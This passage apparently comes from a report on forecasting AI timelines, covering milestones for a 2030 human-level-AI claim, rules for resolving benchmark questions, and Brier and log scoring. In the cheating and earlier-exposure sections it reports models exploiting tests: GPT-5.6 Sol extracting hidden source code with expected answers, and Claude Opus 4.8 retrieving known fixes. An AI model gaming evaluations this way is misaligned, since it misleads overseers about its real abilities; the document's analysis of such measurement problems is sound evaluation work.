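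This test is much harder than the short chats behind most claims that a computer has passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil himself rejected one such claim in 2014, for a chatbot called Eugene Goostman. Still, Barnett (2020) put the wager to Metaculus users in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and by October 2025 they gave the computer an 85% chance.

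The wager would make a poor milestone for the 2030 claim. People who hold the late view mostly accept that models converse well, so a pass would not surprise them much. A failure would be hard to interpret, because a judge might recognise the machine by how much it knew, and AI companies have little reason to train a model to pass as a person. The superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study gave a pass a 43% chance but expected it to remove only 0.27% of their uncertainty about extinction. The figure might be higher for uncertainty about timelines.

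### Five milestones for the 2030 claim

Each of the five milestones below tests one ability that the 2030 target requires. The probabilities are illustrative. A forecaster would replace them with their own and ask someone with the opposite view to fill in the column for that view.

| Milestone | Due by the end of | Chance if early | Chance if late | Early view if it happens | Early view if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
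|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar interactive tasks | 2027 | 90% | 60% | 50% | 14% | 9% |
| Important unsolved problems outside mathematics | 2028 | 60% | 20% | 67% | 25% | 12% |
| Research accepted by blind reviewers | 2028 | 80% | 40% | 57% | 18% | 12% |
| Learning on the job | 2029 | 70% | 15% | 76% | 19% | 24% |
| A physical task with feedback | 2029 | 50% | 30% | 53% | 32% | 3% |

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 would be too easy for the interactive milestone, since GPT-6 Astra already does well on it. The milestone should use environments that developers have not seen and that each take a capable person several hours, and it should require AI to do as well as such people on a first attempt. People who hold the late view may also expect AI to achieve this, because players of a game quickly find out whether a move worked. The milestone is therefore mainly useful as an early warning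 that the early view may be wrong. If AI still can't do it by the end of 2027, the probability of the early view falls to 14%, three years before the claim's deadline.

Two years ago, solving unsolved problems in mathematics would have been a good milestone. Taylor's collection includes a five-year bet from 2025, between Besiroglu and the mathematician Daniel Litt, on whether AI will write number theory papers good enough for a top journal at $100,000 or less each. After the mathematical results of 2026, someone with the late view could expect Besiroglu to win and still hold that view, since a computer can check a proof. This milestone therefore excludes mathematics. Before the test begins, specialists in fields such as chemistry, engineering and economics would list unsolved problems they consider important, and AI would have to solve several without help in choosing an approach. The specialists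 should prefer problems whose solutions they can check within months, or the result will come too late to use.

To meet the research milestone, AI must choose its own questions, carry out the research and write papers that reviewers accept about as often as those of experienced researchers. The reviewers must not know which papers are the AI's. In a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents were some way from meeting this standard. The late view still gets 40%, because reviewers sometimes accept polished papers with little in them and much AI research can be scored automatically. Leaving AI research out would make the milestone more informative.

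Learning on the job separates the views best, because it is the ability that Patel and other sceptics most often say AI lacks. To meet this milestone, an AI system would start the same unfamiliar job as several new employees, with the same training, and improve as much as they did over three months. Ordinary benchmarks can't show this, because they test a model over hours at most. The nearest existing test may be EBR-bench, which measures whether models improve with experience at a complex board game. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled with it, but that was before GPT-6 Astra came out. A much better score in 2027 would be a reason to expect the full milestone sooner.

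To meet the physical milestone, a robot must find and repair faults in kinds of machines it has not seen before, as often as a trained technician does. The robot has to try something, see what happens and try something else. Robots are improving quickly. *The Memo* reports that in July 2026 Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controlled a whole humanoid robot that could tie knots and seal plastic bags, but these are much shorter jobs than a repair. The milestone removes only 3% of the uncertainty because the 2030 target leaves out physical work, and robots could fall behind for reasons unrelated to open-ended thinking. It would matter more under a target that included physical work.

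The five results will overlap, since one much better model could bring about several of them within months. McCaslin and colleagues found a large overlap when they asked superforecasters how four events would change their estimate of extinction risk. Taken separately, the events would have multiplied that estimate by 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4 on average. Together these make a factor of about 1,400, which would take the starting estimate of 0.25% far above 100%. When asked directly about all four events happening together, the superforecasters gave a factor of 10.7. The overlap explains only part of the difference, because a few extreme answers inflated the separate averages. A forecaster who uses the five milestones should still ask for probabilities of the likeliest combinations, beginning with the two due in 2028, because a system that solved important problems in chemistry would probably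 get its papers past reviewers too.

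## Writing criteria that settle each milestone

The five milestones for the 2030 claim are only short descriptions so far, so two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether a milestone had been reached. Forecasters can prevent such disputes by agreeing on resolution criteria, the written rules that decide the answer, before anyone gives a probability. Several cases from 2026 show how one missing detail in these rules can change the answer from yes to no.

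### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether players can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, so it would have met a milestone of "80% on ARC-AGI-3" only with the second. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With that harness, the model scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

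OpenAI had already criticised the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

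OpenAI is right if the question is what a system can do, because nobody would choose an agent that forgets its reasoning after each step. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Many press reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's launch coverage made the same comparison. The 2030 claim is about ability, so its criteria should allow any harness that the testers name in advance.

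### Cheating

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

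| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A 24-hour milestone would have been met under two of these rules but not under METR's usual one. The lowest and highest estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement, so the criteria should also state whether an estimate outside the test's reliable range counts.

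Treating cheating as failure is the best default, since an employer would not accept work done that way. But it can understate ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so testers could repeat those tasks once with a clearer warning against cheating.

### Faulty tests

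OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 82 (59.4%) of 138 audited problems that models often failed. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. A system that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%. The forecasters who expected 90% by the end of 2025 were therefore predicting a score that a model could reach only by guessing unstated requirements or remembering the answers.

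Faults can also make a test too easy. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. Engineers judged 34.1% of its 731 public tasks to be broken, and an automated review backed by a researcher put the figure at 27.4%. Some tests rejected correct work and others accepted incomplete repairs, so a reported score could be too low or too high.

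Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. In June 2026 it released a new version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. It is therefore safer to ask which model leads than whether any model passes a threshold. Errors also affect scores more on small tests. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, now has 41 private problems, so one faulty problem can change a score by 2.4 percentage points.

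The date on which a question is settled also matters. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a warning that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Anyone settling a question at the end of that month would have had to use scores that Epoch AI already expected to change.

### The human standard, the budget and earlier exposure

"As well as people" can mean very different scores on the same test. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play its games and set the human baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This standard is demanding because it leaves out the people who failed. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is above that average but below the human baseline of 100%, though the comparison is rough because its score comes from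 different games. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes the same dispute over AGI in general. The criteria should also state whether the people may use AI, since many professionals now do.

A larger budget or more attempts can change a result as much as a better model can. GPT-6 Astra solved two of Epoch AI's 68 Erdős problems under the official limits, and five when Epoch AI allowed more money and more attempts. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (word fragments) on FrontierMath because they were increasingly running out, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It reran only some recent models, so older scores on the chart came from a much smaller budget.

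Models may also have seen the answers before the test. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Models can also look up answers during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor, a company that sells coding software. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Its scores dropped sharply once Cursor blocked access to the project history and most of the internet.

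A rule about what data a model may be trained on is almost impossible to enforce, because developers don't publish their training data. It is much easier to check when someone wrote a problem, so the criteria should require problems that are newer than the model.

### Judges, dates, records and withdrawn tests

The market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* would settle as yes if "industry experts" agreed that AI had met Metaculus's weak AGI question. Its rules did not specify which experts or how many had to agree. One trader refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased. Naming the judges, or the body that will appoint them, removes most of this problem.

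Deadlines are ambiguous when judging takes a long time. Suppose a question asks whether AI will solve one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems by the end of 2026. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September, but formal acceptance could take years, so the answer depends on which event counts. Metaculus's strong AGI question avoids this ambiguity by using the date when someone first publicly described the system, even if the judges accept it later.

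The criteria also need one source of record. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that OpenAI had changed five figures. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. If a milestone of 80% had relied on this page, it would have been met at first, unmet after the first change and met again after the second. Independent testers are a better source, but their independence has limits. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

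Finally, a test may disappear. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after the audit, and Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI still lists the older test, but its page *SWE-bench Verified* labels it "Flawed". Cancelling a question when its test disappears would remove mostly questions that were likely to resolve as yes, because testers often retire a test when models have become too good at it.

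The table gives sample wording for each item. The numbers are examples, and a real question would need its own.

| Item | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Harness | Any harness that the testers name before the test |
| Cheating | A task counts as failed if reviewers find cheating |
| Faulty tasks | Corrections count if the testers publish them before the deadline |
| Human group | The median of 20 people with five years' experience, including those who fail, working without AI |
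| Budget and attempts | One attempt per task, with at most $300 and 72 hours |
| Exposure | Only tasks that someone wrote after the model's release, with no internet access |
| Judges | Three specialists whom a named body appoints, deciding by majority |
| Deadline | The system must finish by 31 December, and the judges have six more months |
| Source of record | The testers' first full report |
| Withdrawal | The last score on the original test decides. If there is none, the question is void |

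### Questions that went wrong

Metaculus's question about weakly general AI was meant to describe a system that could do what a typical college graduate finds easy. Two of its four tests no longer match that intention well:

- The Turing test had to be of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer runs. A judge today could expose most models by asking for something that their developers have trained them to refuse, which has little to do with ability.
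- The system may have had fewer than ten SAT papers, the American university entrance exam, in its training data. This rule was a sensible way to stop developers from drilling a system on the exam. Current models learn from so much of the internet that they have almost certainly seen more than ten, so a model could get every answer right and still not qualify.

The question also requires a single "unified" system, to rule out four specialised programs joined together. But a developer could apparently meet this requirement by training one model separately for each test. The criteria can therefore admit a narrow system, as well as exclude a general one.

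A title can mislead forecasters too. Metaculus once called its strong question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and someone who read only that title would not know that the answer depended on four tests. The question can also resolve without anyone running those tests, because a "confident credible statement" from the developers is enough, which leaves the decision to the people with the most to gain from a yes.

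The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its question about three scenarios for 2030 because it had reported a predicted share of votes as a probability, but the scenarios also had faults. In the "slow" scenario, which had the least progress of the three, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and could make a song as good as one from a major record label. A panel member who expected AI to stall therefore had to treat "slow" as the best match. Some readers thought this scenario was close to AGI, while others thought it had already happened.

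Asking for vote shares also left some people without a clear answer. Someone who gives a 51% chance to an obvious, overwhelming breakthrough and a 49% chance to no progress would expect nearly everyone to choose "rapid" in the first case and nearly nobody in the second. They could answer 100%, the most likely result, or 51%, the average, and a reader would not know which they meant. The institute could avoid this by asking for the probability that most of the panel will choose each scenario, and by adding a fourth option, "less than slow".

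The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, used the phrase "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining AGI. People already disagree about whether current systems are AGI, so even with the same test results, they would disagree at the end of 2027 about whether the claim was true.

### Judging work that no benchmark covers

Most open-ended work has no benchmark, so the criteria have to rely on people's judgement or behaviour. Forecasters can choose among four methods, which differ a good deal in cost and in the direction of their likely errors.

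An expert panel examines the AI's work and decides whether it is good enough. Mathematicians who met at Harvard to grade AI proofs needed two days of intensive review, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. The panel accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, but some answers were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain. Style can also affect judgement. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes some AI solutions as correct but strange or clunky. The main bias comes from choosing the panel, because sceptics and enthusiasts may set different standards. Panel members who know that all the work comes from AI may also judge it more harshly or more generously than a colleague's.

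In a blind comparison, reviewers see human and AI work together without being told which is which. This removes most of the bias for or against AI and provides a human standard. It is also the most expensive method, because somebody has to produce the human work. In Si and colleagues' study of research ideas, 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. At $50 an hour, that would come to at least $215,000 before any reviewing. OpenAI calls a related approach, in which experts write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". Reviewers may still recognise a model's style, which testers can check by asking them to guess who wrote each piece. Reviewers may also prefer polished writing that hides a weak argument.

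Revealed choices are decisions that people make with their own money, such as whom a firm employs. For example, a milestone might require three of the ten largest engineering consultancies to let AI investigate equipment failures without a human check. This evidence costs little to collect, and a firm that chooses badly loses money. But the method usually dates a milestone too late, because laws, customers and habit slow adoption. It can also date one too early, since a firm may replace a good employee with a worse system that costs almost nothing. A company may blame AI for job cuts that it would have made anyway. The criteria should therefore count work that a firm hands to AI at a stated level of responsibility, and ignore job cuts.

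Settling a milestone by a later vote takes the least work. The Forecasting Research Institute's majority vote on whether AGI exists, for example, requires only one more survey question. However, the result depends on who is on the panel that year, and members who have forecast an early or late date may vote to prove themselves right. Chance differences in who takes part can also change the date on which support reaches a majority. If 300 members vote and opinion is evenly split, these differences typically move the result by about three points. If support for "AGI exists" is rising by only two points a year, that alone could shift the date by more than a year.

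A vote is adequate for a broad question such as whether AGI exists, where no single test would satisfy everyone. A blind comparison is worth the effort for the research milestone, because journals already use expert reviewers to decide which papers to accept.

### The research milestone in full

A first draft of the criterion for blind-reviewed research leaves out AI research and uses four fields in which researchers can often work with existing data:

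The answer is yes if, by 31 December 2028, a published trial shows that reviewers accepted research papers by one AI system at least as often as papers by experienced researchers. The trial must compare at least 40 AI papers with 40 human papers, ten of each in economics, ecology, epidemiology and linguistics. Each human author must have published at least five peer-reviewed papers in the field. The AI system must choose its own questions, analyse existing data and write the papers without human help, and each paper may cost at most five times as much as a human paper. The organisers must not change the harness once the trial starts. Three specialists who do not know which papers are the AI's must judge each paper by the standards of a leading journal, and the majority decides. A paper with invented data or sources counts as rejected. The trial's first published report is the source of record.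 If nobody has published such a trial by the deadline, the answer is no.

A developer could exploit this milestone by producing far more papers than it enters. If only 5% of a system's papers are good enough, 1,000 attempts will yield about 50 good ones, and the company's staff could pick the best 40. The staff would then supply the judgement that the milestone is supposed to test. The cost limit would not stop them, since it applies to each paper entered and doesn't count the cost of the other 960. The milestone should let only the system itself choose among its papers, and should count the cost of everything it discards.

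The human papers could also be poor, because the rules allow researchers to send in old drafts that they never expected to publish. If reviewers rejected all 80 papers, the AI's and the researchers' acceptance rates would both be zero. The AI's papers would then have been accepted "at least as often" as the researchers', and the answer would be yes. To prevent this, the trial should use human papers that researchers were about to submit to a leading journal, and reviewers should have to accept a minimum number of them.

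Finally, any published trial counts, so developers can keep running trials until their system passes. Suppose a system is clearly worse than the researchers but has a 15% chance of passing one trial through luck. With eight trials, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73%, and the developer need not publish the failures. The same sentence can also produce a wrong "no", because if nobody pays for a trial, the answer is no however good AI has become. A single trial, with an organiser and funding in place before forecasting begins, would address both problems.

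Luck affects an honest trial as well. If reviewers accept 40% of papers from both sides on average, a system exactly as good as the researchers has only about a 55% chance of getting at least as many acceptances. Allowing it to fall four papers short raises this to about 85%. A system whose papers reviewers accept only half as often would still pass about 19% of the time, which more papers would reduce. The mended version includes this margin:

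> The answer is yes if an AI system finishes 40 research papers by 31 December 2028 and blind reviewers accept at most four fewer of them than of 40 human papers. Only the trial that the named university registers during 2028 counts, and the university must fix the AI system and harness when it registers the trial. Economics, ecology, epidemiology and linguistics each supply ten AI and ten human papers. The human papers must be new, written by researchers with at least five publications who used AI only to correct the language and were about to submit the papers to a leading journal. The AI system must choose its questions, analyse existing data and write without human help. Its total cost, including abandoned drafts, may not exceed five times that of the human papers. Only the system may choose among its papers. The university removes clues to authorship and sends each paper to three specialists,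 who decide by majority whether it meets the standards of a leading journal. A paper with invented data, invented sources or an already published result is rejected. The university's first report, due by 30 June 2029, is the source of record. The question is void if no report appears by then or if reviewers accept fewer than 12 human papers.

If each review takes six hours at $100 an hour, the 240 reviews would cost $144,000, plus the cost of running the AI system. The rule about the researchers' own use of AI is the hardest to enforce, because the university has to rely on what they report. If some of them used AI for more than help with the language, their papers would probably be better and the milestone harder to reach. A forecaster should allow for that when estimating the milestone's probability, and should base the estimate on this final text, not on the one-line description.

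## Scoring the forecast and revising it

One result can't show whether a probability between 0% and 100% was right, because an event with a 30% chance sometimes happens. Forecasters therefore use scoring rules to score each probability once the outcome is known, and compare average scores over many questions.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

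Brier score = (p − o)²

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −log₂(probability of the actual outcome)

Lower is better on both the Brier score and the base-2 log score. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 1. Taylor reports that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so he scores 0.36 and 1.32, slightly worse than if he had answered 50%.

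With either rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If someone believes the probability is q and states p, their expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part does not depend on p, so the total is lowest when p equals q. The expected logarithmic score, −q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂(1 − p), is also lowest there. The plain distance between p and o is simpler but rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes the probability is 70% would expect a distance of 0.42 if they said 70% and only 0.30 if they said 100%.

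The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong.

| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 10.0 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier score hardly separates 1% from 0.1%, although someone who prepared for a 1% risk might have acted quite differently from someone who prepared for 0.1%. The logarithmic score, in base 2, adds 3.3 to the penalty each time the probability given to the actual outcome falls by a factor of ten. Lifland and colleagues' August model had given less than 4% to the speed-up they inferred in November 2026. If the inference is right, the model's penalty is at least 0.92 on the Brier score and 4.6 on the logarithmic score. However, a single careless 0% for something that then happens makes a forecaster's logarithmic score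 permanently infinite, so it is sensible to report both scores.

### Five linked milestones

A good score on five questions is weaker evidence of skill if the answers are correlated. Suppose someone with no skill guesses on five yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to resolve either way. If the questions are independent, they get all five right one time in 32. If a single new model would settle all five the same way, guessing "yes" on every question gets all five right half the time.

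Most real cases lie in between. If ρ is the average correlation between results (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), then n questions carry roughly as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The five milestones for the 2030 claim overlap, and one long slowdown could delay them all. If the correlation between milestones is 0.5, five count as only 1.7 independent ones, and even 100 would count as fewer than two. Testing a forecaster's skill therefore calls for questions on other subjects, because more AI milestones of the same kind will hardly help.

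### Scoring a date before it arrives

A date forecast can be scored at the end of each year by the probability it gave to what has happened so far. Forecasters A and B from the start of the report have the same median but different spreads. A gave a 66% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by the end of 2029, and B gave 85%. If it has not arrived by then, their logarithmic scores are 0.60 and 0.23, and the evidence favours B by only 1.3 to 1. Waiting longer never increases B's lead, because both gave a 50% chance of no arrival by the end of 2031. If human-level AI still has not arrived by the end of 2035, A leads by 3 to 1, because A left 30% for later dates and B left 10%.

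Real forecasts can take just as long to tell apart by their accuracy. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo put a 90% probability on the automated coder arriving by April 2030, while Lifland's median was January 2030. If there is still no automated coder at the end of April 2030, Lifland will have given that outcome nearly five times the probability that Kokotajlo did. But both forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so neither could be scored after a deliberate slowdown. The group admits it had not made this assumption clear before.

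### The pace of *AI 2027*

Forecasters can score a forecast before its final outcome is known by comparing its intermediate predictions with what happened. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo did this for the 2025 part of *AI 2027*. They scored 15 numerical predictions about benchmarks, time horizons, revenue and valuation, computing power, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

For each prediction, they estimated a pace of progress, where 100% means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 50% means that it was half as fast. For example, a change that takes six months in the scenario but nine in reality has a pace of 67%. They then averaged the paces within and across categories. This gave 58–66%, depending on the kind of average, which they summarized as about 65%.

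| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Dividing a forecast's original wait by the pace of progress gives a new date. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by a pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for that moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

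By the summer the group's figure had risen from 65% to about 75%. Its August update gives a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged. But Lifland and colleagues had also removed some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly. Dropping expired predictions makes sense when measuring current pace, but it makes the rise weak evidence of whether progress sped up.

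Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and several of their decisions affected the result:

- Averaging over the 15 predictions instead of the categories would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. That is a good reason, and it gave the less flattering figure.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace on the graph they had published in 2025. The graph contained an error, and against a corrected version the pace was 104%. Readers in 2025 had seen only the first version.
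- They had to estimate how much AI speeds up research, so the "outcome" was partly their own opinion. They judged it behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025. The AI Futures Project says it wishes it had better estimates. By November it had put a closely related measure five months ahead of the scenario.

They also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. One reader objected that the scenario has companies updating models "frequently" but doesn't specify how often, so the grader has to decide what counts.

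Even an independent grader could not have given *AI 2027* a Brier score for these predictions, because it is a single story with no probabilities for its steps. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would be a serious miss for someone who had been almost certain of its dates, but not for someone who had thought them a little early.

### Predictions with several parts

The State of AI Report also grades its own forecasts, but these are short predictions for the next 12 months, each marked a hit, a partial or a miss. The report marks a prediction as partial if it was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of the event or who was responsible. A partial earns half credit. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two were hits, five were partials and three were misses, which gives a score of 20% on hits alone and 45% with half credit.

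Some of the predictions marked partial combined two claims. One was that opposition to data centres would spread across the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains that the opposition became a campaign issue, but the report came out before the November vote. Another was that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. He issued an order against such laws, but the report found no such ruling.

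Half credit rewards adding an easy part to a hard prediction. Suppose the easy part has a 90% chance of coming true, the hard part has a 10% chance, and the two are independent. Both come true only 9% of the time, but if getting just one right earns half credit, the expected score is 50%. A forecaster should either write two separate questions or accept that "A and B" is false unless both happen. Because the report gives no probabilities, its hit rate also depends on how daring its predictions are. The report acknowledges that predicting nothing unusual would score well.

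The State of AI Report never edits its old predictions and publishes a reason for every mark, so readers can check them. Some marks look generous. In 2021 it predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy on a standard test (90.88%) with a tenth of the parameters. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* counts this as a hit because a model reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, which is at best a partial hit under the report's own definition.

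An outside grader may score a different claim from the one the forecaster made. AI Forecast Ledger publishes a rule for each forecast and has two AI models check its verdicts blind. But when Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, so people should stop training radiologists, the site graded him on whether the number of radiologists fell. He would probably also have missed on whether deep learning would do better. The best protection is for the forecaster to write the criteria and for someone else to apply them.

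### The five milestones in two futures

The running example gives the early view a 40% chance and the late view 60%. Weighting each view's forecasts by these chances gives a combined forecast for each of the five milestones: 72% for unfamiliar interactive tasks, 36% for unsolved problems outside mathematics, 56% for research accepted by blind reviewers, 37% for learning on the job and 38% for the physical task.

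The table gives average scores for two hypothetical futures, as of the start of 2030. In the first, AI has met every milestone except the physical one. In the second, it has met only the interactive one. In both, nobody has yet tested the full 2030 target. The scores are for the forecaster, someone certain of each view, and someone who answered 50% throughout.

| Forecast | Brier, first future | Brier, second future | Logarithmic, first future | Logarithmic, second future |
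|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Early view only | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| Late view only | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| 50% for everything | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In both futures, the forecaster's score falls between those of the two views, as it would for anyone who divides their belief between them. Even if all five probabilities were exactly right, the expected Brier score would be 0.23, so a score of 0.24 isn't as poor as it looks. A forecaster can't show much skill on five questions with probabilities this close to 50%.

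The logarithmic scores also show how far to revise the forecast. In the first future, the two views' total scores over five questions differ by 4.9, so the results are 2^4.9, or about 30, times as probable on the early view as on the late one. Applying Bayes' rule with this combined likelihood ratio raises the probability of the early view from 40% to 95%, and that of the 2030 claim from 23% to 48%. In the second future, the results are 16 times as probable on the late view as on the early one, and the probability of the 2030 claim falls to 7%.

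Both revisions are too large because they treat the milestones as independent once we know which view is right. A more careful revision would take the results in order and estimate the chance of each one under each view, given the results before it. The chance that blind reviewers would accept AI research was 80% on the early view and 40% on the late view, a ratio of 2. But if AI has already solved important problems outside mathematics, those chances might be 95% and 75%, which lowers the ratio to about 1.3.

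A quicker method uses the effective number of questions. Part of the correlation between milestones comes from the views themselves, so the remaining correlation should be lower than the 0.5 used earlier. If it is 0.25, five milestones count as 2.5, or half their actual number, so the forecaster takes the square root of the combined ratio.

| | First future | Second future |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, early to late | 30 to 1 | 1 to 16 |
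| Chance of the 2030 claim | 48% | 7% |
| Likelihood ratio, corrected for dependence | 5.5 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| **Chance of the 2030 claim, corrected** | **40%** | **11%** |

The correction is rough, but leaving it out would be worse. In this calculation, the claim's probability can't rise above 50%, whatever the milestone results, because the claim has only a 50% chance even if the early view is right. If AI met four milestones years ahead of their deadlines, the forecaster should raise that 50% figure too.

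### Rules for revising

**Forecasters should write down beforehand how each result will change the forecast.** If AI meets the learning milestone, the probability of the 2030 claim should rise to 39%, and if it doesn't, the probability should fall to 14%. The milestone has a 37% chance of being met, so the weighted average is 0.37 × 39% + 0.63 × 14%, or 23%, which is the current forecast. If the average differed from the current forecast, at least one of the numbers would be wrong. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027, lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts.

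The same arithmetic means that a forecaster who expects the next report to raise their probability should raise it now. thezvi complains that many people who changed their dates after METR's study of Anthropic should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already described how fast they were progressing. That is a little harsh, because an outside check on a company's claims is new evidence, but anyone who was confident what METR would find had no reason to wait.

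**Forecasters should keep the old target when they add a new one.** In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this alone brings the date forward by about six months, out of the roughly year and a half that his median moved. Kokotajlo and colleagues listed the change among their reasons, so readers can separate it from the evidence of faster progress. Forecasters can add new measures on the same terms. For example, the State of AI Report predicts for 2027 that an agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks after a month of working for customers, with no change to the underlying model. A forecaster could add this as an early sign of learning on the job, but should still score the original milestone.

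Whether a milestone was met is a separate question from how far it should move the forecast. A milestone that AI meets under the written criteria counts as met, even if it proved too easy. In 2024 the State of AI Report predicted that a major machine learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by AI. A workshop did so in 2025, and the report counted the prediction as correct. Yet more than a year later, agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues still failed at the open-ended part of research.

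Suppose AI meets the learning milestone, but the developer turns out to have trained it on thousands of simulations of that job. The forecaster might then put the chance of this result at 75% if the early view is right and 60% if the late view is right, instead of 70% and 15%. The probability of the early view would rise from 40% to 45%, instead of to 76%. To avoid explaining away every success, the forecaster should agree beforehand on a repeat test with jobs that someone else chooses. If the system does as well on that test, the full revision to 76% applies.

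Declaring a result before checking the forecast's wording is also risky. *Hurtling through 2026* describes a forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of new theorems, the forecast seemed plainly wrong, but on a second look this was less clear.

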